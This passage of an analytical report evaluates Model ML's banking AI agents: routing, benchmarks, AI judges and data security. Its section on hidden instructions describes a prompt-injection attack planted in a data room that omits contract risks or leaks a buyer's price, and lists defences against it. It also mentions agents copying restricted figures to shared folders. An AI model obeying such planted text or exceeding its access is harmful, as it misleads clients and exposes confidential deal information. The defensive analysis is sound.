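In August, Model ML found that no cheaper model came close enough to the leader in analytical finance to justify the saving. A month later, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored within a point of the leader and cost 86% less. A bank that had chosen an expensive model in August and stopped testing would have missed it.

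In research across many documents, Gemini 3.6 Flash led in August, but its successor finished more than 13 points behind Sol. Perhaps the newer model is worse at this work, or Model ML changed the test. Either way, it would be risky to replace a model with its maker's next version without testing it first.

In September, Astra cost $4.65 per presentation, Sol $2.01 and Fable 5.1 $12.71. Sol cost less than a sixth as much as Fable 5.1, whereas in August it had cost about a third as much as Fable 5. Model ML gave no reason for the change.

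Model ML also wrote that Astra was cheaper than the next-best model in three of the four categories it led, but the published figures don't support this. In analytical finance and in research across many documents, the closest rival Model ML named was cheaper.

More models have appeared since. In a ranking of AI models on spreadsheet work, published with Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Fable 5.1 and Astra scored about 23%. These scores can't be compared with Model ML's because the tests differ, but anyone choosing a model today would want to consider the top three.

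### Independent tests of routing

The argument for routing starts from the idea that AI models are good at different things. Rogo, a rival of Model ML, found some support for this in its own benchmark of 928 finance questions. The top three models were within 0.3 percentage points overall, but GPT-5.5 did best on mergers and capital structure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on earnings quality, and Claude Opus 4.7 on private capital and forecasting. Some of these leads may be luck, because each category contains only a fraction of the questions.

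A router also has to predict which model will do better on a new task, which has proved difficult. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (Kumar and Saminathan, 2026) tested four open-source routers on 290 tasks, including general questions, customer service and web browsing. Each router could choose a cheap, mid-priced or expensive model. Three of them chose the same one almost every time. The router with the best average ranking did no better than always using the mid-priced model, except for a difference of 0.3 percentage points on one benchmark.

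The fourth router did vary its choices, but the researchers detected no benefit from how it matched tasks to models. On web browsing, the router's own recorded cost was about twice that of the models it selected.

Better routing could still improve results. On the general questions, the best single model succeeded 80% of the time, while picking the best model for each question with hindsight would have raised this to about 92%. The routers mostly ran on standard settings, and none of the tasks came from banking, so a router tuned well for finance could do better.

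Unfamiliar work is a more serious problem for Model ML, since every deal is somewhat different. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested routers on kinds of tasks they had not been trained on. Always using the largest model scored 64.5%, while two established routers scored 44.6% and 52.5%. On one set of questions, both did worse than the smallest model. The paper's own router did slightly better than the largest model, scoring 66.1%. However, *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that, ignoring cost, none of the routers it compared beat the best single model on unfamiliar queries.

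Using a strong AI model as the router doesn't solve the problem either. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) tested eight models on choosing the right model for coding tasks, and all eight did worse than a simple reference policy. Claude Opus 4.6 was the worst at routing, even though it was the best of the eight at coding. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes another failure, "routing collapse", in which a router sends more and more work to the most expensive model as its budget grows, even when a cheaper one would do.

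Most of these studies test whether routing can beat the best model, but a bank may be satisfied with nearly the same quality for less money. LiteLLM reports that its router got identical results on a set of school maths problems at a fifth of the price, but saved least on long programming jobs. Agents' work for bankers looks more like those programming jobs than the maths problems.

The Composite compares individual AI models, so it does not show how well Model ML's router chooses among them. A bank could test the router by running a sample of its own tasks twice, once through the router and once using a good mid-priced model for every task, and comparing quality and cost.

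### Do Model ML's own models cost only 2% as much?

Model ML also routes some work to models it has fine-tuned, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular kind of task. Each example pairs an input, such as a page of a filing, with a good answer, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make such answers more likely. A small model can become very good at a narrow task this way, and it costs less to run than a large one because each token needs less computation. Open-weight models suit fine-tuning because anyone with the parameters can change them.

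In its November 2026 funding announcement, published by General Atlantic, Model ML said its fine-tuned open-weight models cost 2% as much to run as frontier models, are five times faster in most cases, and are at least as accurate. These claims apply only to the workloads the fine-tuned models handle. The announcement describes their share of the work as "growing" but gives no number. It also does not name the tasks, the open-weight models it started from, or the frontier models used for comparison.

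The cost claim is believable. In July, Model ML reported that GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, two open-weight models running on its own processors, reached usable accuracy for a few cents per task. Astra costs $1.61 for a workflow task, and 2% of that is about 3 cents. But Terra, which any competitor can buy from OpenAI, already cost about 2% as much as Fable 5 on single filings. If Model ML's figure uses Fable 5 as its baseline, its own models may be no cheaper than Terra on that work.

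When a company runs a model on its own processors, the cost per task also depends on how busy they are. A server that costs $20 an hour and completes 500 tasks an hour costs 4 cents per task. If it completes only 50, the cost is 40 cents. Model ML often installs its software inside a customer's systems, and a bank with a private copy of a model cannot use idle processors for other customers' work. The announcement does not specify whether the 2% accounts for idle time or the cost of training.

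Even if the figure is exact, the effect on the whole bill depends on how much spending moves. If a share s moves, the new bill is (1 − s) + 0.02s, or 1 − 0.98s, times the old one. The bill falls to about 90% of its previous level if a tenth of the spending moves, and to 51% if half does.

Moving most tasks to a cheaper model can affect a much smaller share of spending. At the September costs, a team that used Astra for 800 document lookups and 200 presentations a month would spend $544 on the lookups and $930 on the presentations. Moving every lookup to a model that costs 2% as much would shift 80% of the tasks but only 37% of the spending, so the bill would fall by 36%. It would fall by less if the router had already been sending the lookups to a model cheaper than Astra.

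The speed claim has a similar limit. If the reassigned steps take up 40% of a job's time, making them five times faster shortens the whole job by 32%. Other steps, such as calls to outside data services, take as long as before.

The best comparison of accuracy comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater, whose researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on six tasks such as deciding whether a news article matters to an investor or finding where the standard text in an email begins. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* reports that average accuracy rose from 44.8% to 84.7%, against 78.2% for the best frontier model tested. The tuned model cost about 7% as much per task. Thinking Machines sells the training service that Bridgewater used, so it has an interest in the result. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a tuned model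 can beat frontier models on narrow tasks with short, checkable answers.

Building a working LBO spreadsheet is a very different job. In Model ML's August tests, the gap between open-weight and frontier models almost disappeared in document retrieval but widened in analytical finance and Excel. Tests elsewhere show a similar unevenness:

- Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked 20 models questions about 495 annual reports. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, ranked third in accuracy without any finance tuning by Spörer.
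- In *FinGREAT* (2026), the best small open-weight models came close to proprietary ones when classifying information about net income, but lagged on cash flow.
- *FINESSE-Bench* (2026) found that small specialised financial models lost much of their score when they moved from familiar public benchmarks to exam-style and trading tasks.

The last finding is the most worrying for a company that is expanding quickly. A model trained on American filings may do worse on a Japanese lease or a Spanish loan agreement, and Model ML opened offices in Japan and Spain in 2026. Sending unfamiliar documents to a frontier model would help, but only if the router can identify them.

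### What the models may have learned from

Model ML promises that it never uses customer data to train AI models. That protects its clients, but it also prevents the company from training models on the corrections that bankers make to the agents' drafts, which may be the best training material.

Bridgewater could use its own investors' judgments. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Bridgewater's version of the article, credits the result to these judgments and "not merely public financial text". The team first trained models on labels from people without investment expertise, but the models performed poorly because many of the labels were wrong. It then had its experts recheck the examples on which the model and the labels disagreed. According to Forrester's *The Market Is Finally Making Fine-Tuned Models Happen*, other companies that have tuned open-weight models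 also used their own specialised material, such as Thomson Reuters' legal and tax content.

Model ML has several other possible sources of training data. Public filings, which Captide's technology makes searchable, provide many questions with answers that software can check. The former bankers on Model ML's staff could write examples. The company could also train on answers from frontier models, although the large AI labs generally restrict using their output to build competing models. Any of these could work for teaching a model to find figures or check totals. Teaching it which risks an investment committee will care about probably takes many examples of expert judgment, which Model ML would have to pay people to produce.

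AutoCheck is probably a tuned model. Model ML described it in August 2026 as "fine-tuned for finance" but did not say which model it started from. Proofreading would suit fine-tuning well, because a company can plant errors in public or invented presentations to make training examples, and it knows exactly where the errors are.

A bank considering these models could ask what data they were trained on, and whether "customer data" includes its staff's prompts, edits and ratings as well as its documents. It could also ask for the models' scores on the specific tasks they handle. The 13 models in the August Composite came from outside labs, so the benchmark did not test Model ML's own models.

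## How good the finished work is

Model ML chooses AI models by their scores on the Composite, so its choices can only be as good as the grading. It grades the tasks with fixed checks and AI judges. Fixed checks cover what software can verify without judgment, such as whether a calculated return matches the right answer. AI judges are models that score the work against written criteria, and they cover what no simple rule can, such as whether a slide looks professional.

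### A fixed check on a leveraged buyout

Suppose the task is to model the purchase of a company for $1,000 million. The buyer puts in $400 million of its own money, called equity, and borrows the other $600 million. Five years later it sells the company for $1,200 million, with $400 million of debt still to repay.

- Left for the buyer: $1,200 million − $400 million = $800 million
- Multiple of its money: $800 million ÷ $400 million = 2.0
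- Annual return: 2^(1/5) − 1 = 14.9%

The check allows the multiple and the return to each differ from the expected value by up to 0.5%. If the agent enters the remaining debt as $420 million, the buyer is left with $780 million, the multiple drops to 1.95 and the return drops to 14.3%, so both fail. Overstating the debt by just over $4 million would be enough to push the multiple out of range.

Other fixed checks test the workbook's structure. A "sources and uses" table lists where the money for a purchase comes from and how it is spent, and the two totals have to match. If this deal also had $20 million in fees and the agent listed no funding for them, the uses would total $1,020 million and the sources $1,000 million, and the workbook would fail.

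These checks give the same result every time, but they miss some errors. If the agent enters both the debt and the sale price $20 million too high, the mistakes cancel and the return is still 14.9%. A bigger limitation is that the Composite's Excel tasks specify the inputs. In the pump maker deal, the hard part was deciding whether yearly profit was $50 million or $47 million, and a test that supplies the profit figure can't show whether an agent would have picked the right one.

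### How far to trust AI judges

Model ML checks the layout of presentations geometrically and uses AI judges to compare their style with reference material. The best evidence on such judges comes from Gibert, Despujols and Rochet (2026). They used AI judges while building their own system for banking presentations, then examined the judges in *Better Deck or Different Judge?*

Eight AI models graded the same 17 presentations out of 100 on criteria such as the recommendation, the financial depth and the consistency of the figures. The average score was 75.5 from Claude Sonnet and 93.4 from Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model. Three lenient models rated nine or ten of the presentations fit to send out unchanged, while three stricter ones rated none fit to send. Sonnet also graded an earlier set of presentations twice, five days apart, and its average fell from 86.8 to 73.8. The researchers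 could not find the cause.

The judges agreed on large differences. All eight gave the presentations higher scores over the course of development, and every judge that made the comparison preferred the full system's work to what the same AI model wrote on its own. A big gap between two scores therefore probably reflects a real difference in quality, though a gap of a point or two may not. The absolute scores mean little until bankers have graded some of the same work, and Gibert and colleagues had no bankers' ratings to compare with.

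AI graders seem to do better with narrower questions. In *BankerToolBench*, an AI grader answered an average of 150 pass-or-fail questions per task, such as whether revenue on one slide matches revenue on another. It agreed with bankers' grades 88.2% of the time, while the bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time. Model ML also has its judges grade each criterion separately, with a definition of what each score means, which should make them more consistent than a judge asked for a general impression. The company has not published how often its judges agree with bankers.

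AI judges may also favour work by models from their own family. For this reason, Model ML used judges from several families to grade financial workflows, but it does not mention doing the same for presentations.

### A company that writes its own test

Model ML selects the tasks, writes the criteria, runs the models in its own harness and publishes the results. The tasks are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. The benefit of keeping them private is that AI labs can't train their models on the questions.

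Model ML sells routing, so it gains from a finding that no single AI model is best at everything. It has less reason to favour one supplier over another, but its harness may still give one an advantage. The company refined the agent's instructions in its sessions with OpenAI, and instructions that suit OpenAI's models may suit Anthropic's less well. None of this makes the scores wrong, but they are most useful for choosing a model to run inside Model ML's software, which is why the company built the test.

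### The August 2026 results

OpenAI published detailed Composite results for presentations and Excel workbooks on 10 August 2026. GPT-5.5 is the older OpenAI model in the table.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a presentation | 100% | 76% | 82% | 74% |
| Presentation passed the readiness gate | 43.3% | 26.7% | 32.0% | 16.0% |
| Overall presentation score | 59.9% | 56.7% | 59.3% | 44.4% |
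| Key Excel outputs correct | 83.3% | 82.8% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| Excel workbooks wholly correct | 50.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

More than half of the best model's presentations failed the readiness gate, which OpenAI describes as a test of whether a presentation is ready for substantive review. That is a much lower standard than being ready for a client.

Sol's pass rate on the gate was 16.6 percentage points higher than Opus 5's, and roughly half of that lead comes from Sol delivering a file every time. Opus 5 delivered no file in 24% of cases. About 35% of the presentations it did deliver passed, compared with 43% for Sol. OpenAI gives no reason for the missing files. If Opus 5 was a poor fit with Model ML's document tools, better instructions might fix the problem. Opus 5 scored higher than Sol on layout and chart legibility.

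OpenAI doesn't give exact sample sizes, though it says the presentation test covers hundreds of generated presentations. The percentages are consistent with 150 presentations per model, and 30 workbooks with six key outputs each. If those counts are right, the 16.6-point lead on the readiness gate is unlikely to be due to chance. The ten-point gap in wholly correct workbooks could easily be due to chance, because it is a difference of only three workbooks.

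The two Excel measures diverge because a workbook with five of six outputs right earns most of the credit on the first and none on the second. On the counts above, Sol got 30 outputs wrong across 15 workbooks, while Opus 5 got 31 wrong across only 12. Errors cluster in both cases because one wrong input, such as the debt figure in the LBO example, can make the multiple, the return and anything else that depends on it wrong. If each output had an independent 83.3% chance of being right, only about a third of workbooks would be wholly correct.

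A bank should usually care more about how many workbooks are wholly correct. Someone who receives a workbook with one wrong output doesn't know which one it is, so they have to check all six. The first measure is a better guide to how much repair a draft needs, though if the errors share a cause, one correction may fix them all. Neither measure accounts for the size of an error, so if the correct return is 14.9%, an answer of 14.3% counts the same as an answer of 49%.

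Model ML names Sol as the leader in Excel, but Sol led only on key outputs, where it tied with GPT-5.5 and beat Opus 5 by the equivalent of one output in 180. Sol ranked last in the table for wholly correct workbooks. The structural checks did not separate the models, because every workbook passed the tests for structure, error messages and leftover placeholder text, including those with wrong answers.

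### Outside tests of financial research

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, has long tested them on the research that junior analysts do in company filings. Its *Finance Agent v1.1* has 537 questions, such as how much Netflix's share buybacks changed, in number of shares, between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024. The agent can search US regulatory filings and the web, and an AI judge compares its final answer with an expert's. Claude Opus 4.7 led in May 2026 with 64.4%. The models did best at looking up facts and figures, which is easy but slow for an analyst.

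*Finance Agent v2*, Vals AI's harder second version of the test, has 927 questions in nine categories, most of which require figures from several documents. A jury of three AI models grades each answer against a set of checks. Some checks are "dealbreakers", facts so central that an answer without them scores zero. In June 2026 Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.9%, and no model answered more than 46% of the questions perfectly. The top scores were above 70% in three categories, including earnings analysis, but no higher than 23% in the two hardest, financial modelling and the prices paid in past deals.

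The gap between 70% and 23% matters more to a bank than the average. Unlike looking up revenue, which takes one correct step, a valuation takes many, and each must use the right convention and carry a precise number into the next.

The expected answers can also be questionable. In one published example, the question was whether Centene, an American health insurer, had to pay rebates to its policyholders in 2020 and 2025, and the expected answer was no for both years. An AI model lost marks for answering that some of Centene's local plans had owed rebates, though the company as a whole would not have. The rebate rules do apply at the local level, so the model's answer was at least defensible.

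Scores have risen since June, though some of the rise may come from changes to the test. On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent* leaderboard (version 2.1) with 69.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.9%. Nineteen models scored between 63% and 70%, so the choice among good models now makes only a modest difference to accuracy in this kind of research.

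### Outside tests of spreadsheets

Building a financial model is closer to what Model ML sells. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* tests agents on building complete workbooks that would each take an expert at least five hours, including LBO models, merger models and data room summaries. The agent does every task twice, once with a template and once from scratch. Software compares each cell of the completed template with an expert's workbook, while the version built from scratch earns partial credit for numbers, formulas and presentation.

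In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.7%, followed by Opus 5.5 with 75.9% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 75.7%. When Fable 5.1 built workbooks from scratch, it passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the number checks. The other leading models had a similar gap.

A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even when those cells contain the wrong values. In the pump maker's LBO, an agent could write the sale price formula correctly and still get the wrong price because its profit forecast was too high. A reviewer clicking through the workbook would see only working formulas, and would have to check the source documents to find the error.

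Scores are lowest on tasks that require long chains of calculation. Fable 5.1 scored 70% on LBO models and on valuations based on forecast cash flow, compared with 87% on data room summaries, where an error usually stays in one place.

Agents score higher on short tasks. In September 2026 Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* ranked agents on 160 tasks. One task is to edit an existing merger model and report eight percentages to two decimal places. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 77.1% with partial credit and got 71.3% of tasks completely right on the first attempt. The two figures are close because most of the tasks require very little output. According to *BankerToolBench*, the banking tasks in this test took people 1.4 hours on average, and experts usually graded them on fewer than three criteria.

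The comparison with *BankerToolBench* shows that scores depend heavily on how many criteria must be met at once. The best model tested in April 2026, GPT-5.4, met a little over half of the weighted criteria, but it met every critical one in just 2% of tasks.

### Outside tests of whole deals

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, published 5 November 2026) has the longest assignments, with 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking that take a professional 27 hours on average. The agent gets a short request and a data room of about 19 files, including emails, contracts, earlier spreadsheets and notes that contradict each other. In one task, a seller wants $50.5 million when the deal closes and $3 million more if two new parts go into production. The agent has to work out how much profit the company really made, then recommend a counter-offer.

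Experts wrote an average of 84 criteria per task, covering the result, the evidence the agent used and the soundness of its decisions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 57.6%. Because there were only 21 tasks, its margin of error runs from about 50% to 66%, and the top four models are too close to rank.

The typical error was a correct calculation from the wrong inputs, which fits the pattern in the Excel test. In a lending task, agents correctly calculated how much a company could borrow, but used the wrong earnings figure. In another task, they correctly applied the payment terms of a drug royalty to a forecast that left out a sales channel.

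Agents also failed to use important facts they had found. In one acquisition, a different closing date would have cut the required offer by $1.25 million. Several agents noticed that the buyer could choose the date, but every attempt by the leading models missed the saving. Hahn and colleagues found that agents rarely challenged assumptions in the request and made little effort to reconcile a finance chief's account with an analyst's.

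This kind of failure is hard for a reviewer to catch because the document contains no mistake to find. The missing $1.25 million would not make the slides inconsistent with each other, so AutoCheck's search for contradictions would help little.

*BankerToolBench* recorded cruder errors in the spring. In a merger model, GPT-5.4 added $75 million of cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from costs. One presentation gave a company's yearly revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. Claude Opus 4.6 made attractive spreadsheets, but most of the key values were hardcoded instead of calculated with formulas. The high formula scores in the October Excel test suggest that this is now less of a problem, though Vals AI may also have asked for formulas more explicitly in its tasks.

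### The ranking depends on the test

Four of the five models below scored within a few points of each other on whole deals, but their results on the other tests varied widely. Ranks are in brackets.

| AI model | Research in filings | Excel models | Whole deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.9% (3rd) | 75.9% (2nd) | 54.8% (2nd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.3% (7th) | 75.7% (3rd) | 54.6% (3rd) |
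| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.7% (4th) | 75.2% (4th) | 41.4% (8th) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.8% (21st) | 70.8% (14th) | 54.3% (4th) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.4% (31st) | 71.7% (11th) | 57.6% (1st) |

Astra's results support Model ML's case for testing models on each type of work. Astra scored highest on whole deals, but a bank that picked its model from the research leaderboard would have passed it over. Opus 5.5's results weaken that case. It came second or third in all three tests in the table and second in Mercor's, so a bank that used it for everything would have lost little in quality. But Opus 5.5 cost about $9 a task in each of the three tests, while GPT-6.1 Sol matched it on whole deals for $1.17 a task.

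The harness may explain some of the differences. Hahn and colleagues ran Claude and GPT models in their makers' own coding tools for the whole-deal tasks. Vals AI ran every model in the same harness for version 2 of its research test.

A finance harness might raise all these scores. Gibert and colleagues' system combined a small AI model with a calculation engine, ready-made page plans and automatic checks. Most judges scored its presentations close to those that the much larger Claude Opus wrote directly. The researchers had improved the system over several rounds on the same 17 assignments, so its advantage on new work could be smaller. None of the outside tests described here ran Model ML's harness, so they don't show how much the company adds to the underlying AI models.

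### What a score of 57.6% means

Few of these tests include a human score for comparison, so 57.6% can't be read as a failing grade. An analyst working alone for 27 hours would also miss some of the 84 criteria.

The best available comparison comes from accounting. For *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from a Mercor test. They averaged about 37%, with scores from zero to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best AI models had done worse than the average accountant.

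Those tasks were well defined, while the tasks in *DeepFinance* are deliberately left vague. The two results suggest that AI is already better than junior staff at clearly specified work of moderate length, and that its remaining weakness is choosing inputs and noticing what matters. A bank's instructions therefore affect the quality of the result. For example, an associate who tells the agent which profit figure to use removes one of its most likely errors.

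In April, the bankers who reviewed AI output for *BankerToolBench* did not rate a single document as ready to send. The researchers also set a pass mark for the automated scores to match what the bankers considered nearly good enough to send. The best model reached it on only about 16% of tasks, and in all three attempts on 13%. More than half of the bankers would still have used the output as a starting point, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the 16% is probably out of date.

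The organisations behind these tests have a stake in the results too, since they gain if AI models still need expert help. Handshake AI, which made *BankerToolBench*, supplies AI labs with professionals to train and evaluate their models, and Mercor sells evaluations graded by its own network of bankers. Mercor says senior analysts remain better at precise financial modelling, but its stake is a reason for caution, and it gives no scores for senior analysts.

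### Error rates in real use

Model ML has published scores on test tasks, but no public test measures how often its agents make mistakes in customers' daily work. The company has not published how many wrong figures bankers found in finished documents, or how many reached a client.

Error rates could be lower in real work than in the tests, because customers give the agent their own templates and methods, Model ML's engineers adapt it to each team, and a user can correct it halfway through. Hahn and colleagues, by contrast, switched off the function that lets an agent ask the user a question. Error rates could also be higher in real work, because deals change midway and a bank's files are often messier than a data room of 19 documents.

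The error rate after review matters most. Suppose 20% of draft presentations contain a serious error. If AutoCheck and a banker together catch nine in ten of these, 2% of the finished presentations still contain one. If they catch only half, 10% do. The tests above measure drafts, and there is no public figure for how many errors the review catches.

A bank can measure how often the finished documents contain serious errors. It could pick documents at random, including some in which AutoCheck found nothing, and have someone who has not seen the agent's work rebuild the key figures from the original sources. The sample would need to be fairly large, because even if 100 documents had no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The bank should also check documents that its analysts made without AI in the same way, since it probably doesn't know their error rate either.

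## Client data, security and the rules banks must meet

An agent that drafts a committee presentation needs deal files, client records and often its user's email. Some of these contain inside information, known in the US as material non-public information: facts not yet public that could move a security's price. A bank can lawfully hold this information while it advises on a deal, but must keep it from employees who trade the shares or publish research on them. An agent that can search all the bank's files could reveal it to those employees just by answering a question fully.

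### How an agent could cross an information barrier

Staff who advise companies on deals work on a bank's "private side", while traders and the analysts who publish research on shares work on the "public side". Banks separate the two with information barriers, which combine written rules, restricted folders and often separate floors. If a deal team needs help from someone on the public side, the compliance department must approve and record this, and limit what that person may then trade or publish. Banks also put barriers between deal teams, for example when two teams finance rival bidders.

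Suppose the pump maker's largest customer is a publicly traded chemicals company. In a letter in the data room, the company says it will stop buying pumps because it is about to close two factories, which it has not announced publicly. The bank's deal team is allowed to read the letter, but a research analyst at the same bank who writes about the chemicals company for investors is not.

Now the research analyst asks an agent what might affect the chemicals company's sales next year. If the agent searches through one account that can open every folder, it will find the letter and cite it in a footnote. The agent should instead search with the analyst's own permissions and check them each time the analyst asks a question, because access changes as deals start and end. Even then, someone has to classify the letter correctly, because it sits in a folder about a pump maker and a rule that hides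 files on the chemicals company from the research team would miss it.

An agent's memory is harder to restrict than its access to folders. An agent that worked with the deal team may remember that the chemicals company is closing factories, and revoking its access to the folder does not erase that memory. If a banker moves from deals to research, the folder permissions change, but the agent's memory may move with the banker. Model ML can share memory across a whole organisation, so a fact saved at the wrong level could reach people who never had permission to open its source.

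An agent can also give away a secret without showing any document. If it tells a trader "you do not have access to files on this acquisition", the trader learns that there is an acquisition.

Model ML says that customers use its software in deal advice, on trading desks and in equity research, so the same system may serve both sides of the barrier. According to Model ML's *Maximum security as the minimum requirement*, documents are visible only to the user and the people they share them with, and each connection to email or storage requests only the permissions it needs. Customers can also restrict features to certain groups of staff, but this controls which tools people can use, not which deals they can see. Model ML's security pages do not explain what happens to memory when a user changes teams.

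A bank could test this before it connects any real deals. It could put an invented document containing a distinctive false fact in a folder restricted to the deal team, and let an agent on that team work with it. People outside the team would then ask questions that the fact would answer. The bank should repeat the test after moving a trial user from the deal team to research.

Model ML promises not to train models on customer data, which would close another way for client data to leak. A model trained on deal files might reproduce their contents for anyone who used it, so Microsoft advises software makers to treat a model as about as sensitive as its training data.

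### Where a document travels

Model ML offers three hosting arrangements. In the first, the customer runs the software in its own cloud account and sets the firewall rules and the region where data stays. In the standard arrangement, Model ML gives each customer a separate installation on Microsoft Azure. Model ML says this includes the customer's own private network, databases and file storage, and can be ready in an hour. The third is a hybrid that Model ML does not define publicly, but a likely version keeps documents in the bank's cloud and runs some of the AI steps elsewhere.

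The table follows the chemicals company's letter from storage to the finished slide.

| Stage | Bank's own infrastructure | Separate installation on Azure | Hybrid (likely version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches and stores the letter | Bank's cloud account | Storage reserved for that bank | Bank's cloud account |
| The harness prepares the text | Bank's cloud account | That bank's installation | Either, by agreement |
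| An AI model reads the text | Bank's own Azure, if the model is available there | The installation or an outside supplier | The bank's cloud or an outside supplier |
| The result enters a slide, the logs and perhaps memory | Bank's cloud account | That bank's installation | Either, by agreement |

All three can keep one bank's files separate from another's, but they don't separate teams within a bank, because its traders and deal advisers would normally share the same installation.

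Model ML says it does not process customer data outside the customer's environment, and that nobody, including Model ML, can see it. On the same page, it makes an exception for input that "a user feeds directly into AI nodes", the steps at which the software calls an AI model. That input goes to outside AI suppliers, which neither store it nor train on it, according to Model ML.

That wording suits a person who pastes in a paragraph and asks a question. An agent chooses its own material, so it may send the letter to an AI model without the user having selected it. A bank should therefore make sure the contract covers everything the agent sends, whether or not a user chose it. It should also ask whether a supplier that says it stores nothing still keeps temporary copies to check for abuse.

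Self-hosting avoids the outside supplier only if the AI model also runs inside the bank's cloud. A bank that insists on this limits the router to the models available there, and may lose some of the quality or savings that routing is meant to provide.

An agent's searches can send information about a deal outside the bank, even when the documents stay inside. The agent may query PitchBook or search the web through Perplexity, an AI search company. A search for the pump maker's name with "takeover" and "debt capacity" reveals much about what the bank is doing. The bank can limit this exposure by blocking web search on sensitive deals or restricting the agent to general search terms.

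Client data can also reach Model ML's engineers, who test custom agents on a team's real documents. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody at Model ML can see customer data. Presumably the engineers work inside the customer's environment with its permission. If the documents contain inside information, the engineers also hold it, and the bank should restrict and record their access as it would for its own staff.

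Model ML collects information about its users and processes it in the United States, so European banks also need to know whether that information includes anything about their clients.

### What the security certificates cover

General Atlantic reported alongside the funding round that Model ML holds an ISO/IEC 27001:2022 certificate and has had a SOC 2 Type II audit. Banks commonly require both from software vendors.

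ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To earn the certificate, a company must identify its security risks, choose controls to reduce them, assign responsibility and keep checking that the controls work. An outside auditor examines this system and returns for regular checks. The certificate applies to a stated scope, which may be the whole company or only certain offices and products.

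A SOC 2 audit follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It always covers security and can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. For a Type I report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three months to a year. For example, the auditor might check that a sample of former employees lost access on time.

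Neither exercise checks whether an agent used $50 million or $47 million as the pump maker's profit. The processing integrity category comes closest, since it covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but auditors would not normally rebuild leveraged buyout models to assess it. Model ML has not announced which optional categories its audit included.

Banks also need to check the audit's scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tell auditors to confirm that it includes the training environments, the data pipelines and the systems that run the models. Model ML now fine-tunes its own models and has bought Captide and Flippr, so an audit from before those changes could omit important parts of the product. The company supplies its SOC 2 report and list of subcontractors only under a confidentiality agreement. If a bank hosts the software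 itself, much of the security depends on the bank's own controls, which Model ML's auditor did not examine.

A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how organizations manage AI systems. Microsoft is certified under it for Azure AI Foundry Models, its service for running AI models. Model ML does not list it among its certificates. Certification would show that a company manages AI risks methodically, though it would not show how often its AI makes errors either.

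Some of Model ML's marketing is less precise than its certificates. Its security page has the heading "Encrypted end to end", but strictly that term means only the sender and the recipient can read the data, and an AI model has to read the text to work on it. The page goes on to describe encryption in transit and in storage, which is normal and useful. Customers can also hold their own encryption keys, so a bank that ends the contract could make the stored files unreadable by withdrawing the key.

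### Hidden instructions in a document

An AI model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text. It learns to tell them apart only imperfectly, so a sentence in a document can act as an instruction. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection.

Suppose the seller of the pump maker adds a line of white text to the margin of a contract in the data room, instructing the agent to treat all customer contracts as secure and leave out any right to cancel. A person would not see the line, but the agent would read it. If the attack works, the presentation will omit the risk of losing a fifth of sales, and AutoCheck might not detect the omission.

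An attacker could go further and write a note telling the agent to look up the buyer's maximum price in its email and include it in a web search or a message. This works only if the agent has access to secrets, reads text from outsiders, and can send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, although the note could still distort the analysis.

Deal work is unusually exposed to this. The seller writes most of the documents in a data room and gains directly if the buyer misreads them. Planting the text would be risky for the seller, but a dishonest employee or someone who hacked a law firm could also do it. Agents that start work when an email arrives are even more exposed, since almost anyone can send an email.

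Several safeguards limit the damage:

- The agent reads outside documents with no access to the user's email or to the web.
- The software compares a file's hidden text with what a person would see on the page.
- A person approves anything that leaves the bank.
- The system logs each source and action, so that investigators can trace a bad result.

The first and third are the strongest because they work even when the trick fools the AI model. They also make the agent less useful, since an agent that needs approval for every email cannot do much overnight.

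AI agents can cause harm even without an attacker. Galletti (2026) argued in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent pursuing its assigned goal can take an unexpected step that is hard to spot at the time, and that the problem can grow while the agent keeps working. A tool like Model ML's might, for example, copy restricted figures into a shared folder to use them in a presentation. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) advised banks to decide in advance how much they will delegate, how much harm an error could do and who can step in.

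### What surveys of bankers say about AI agents

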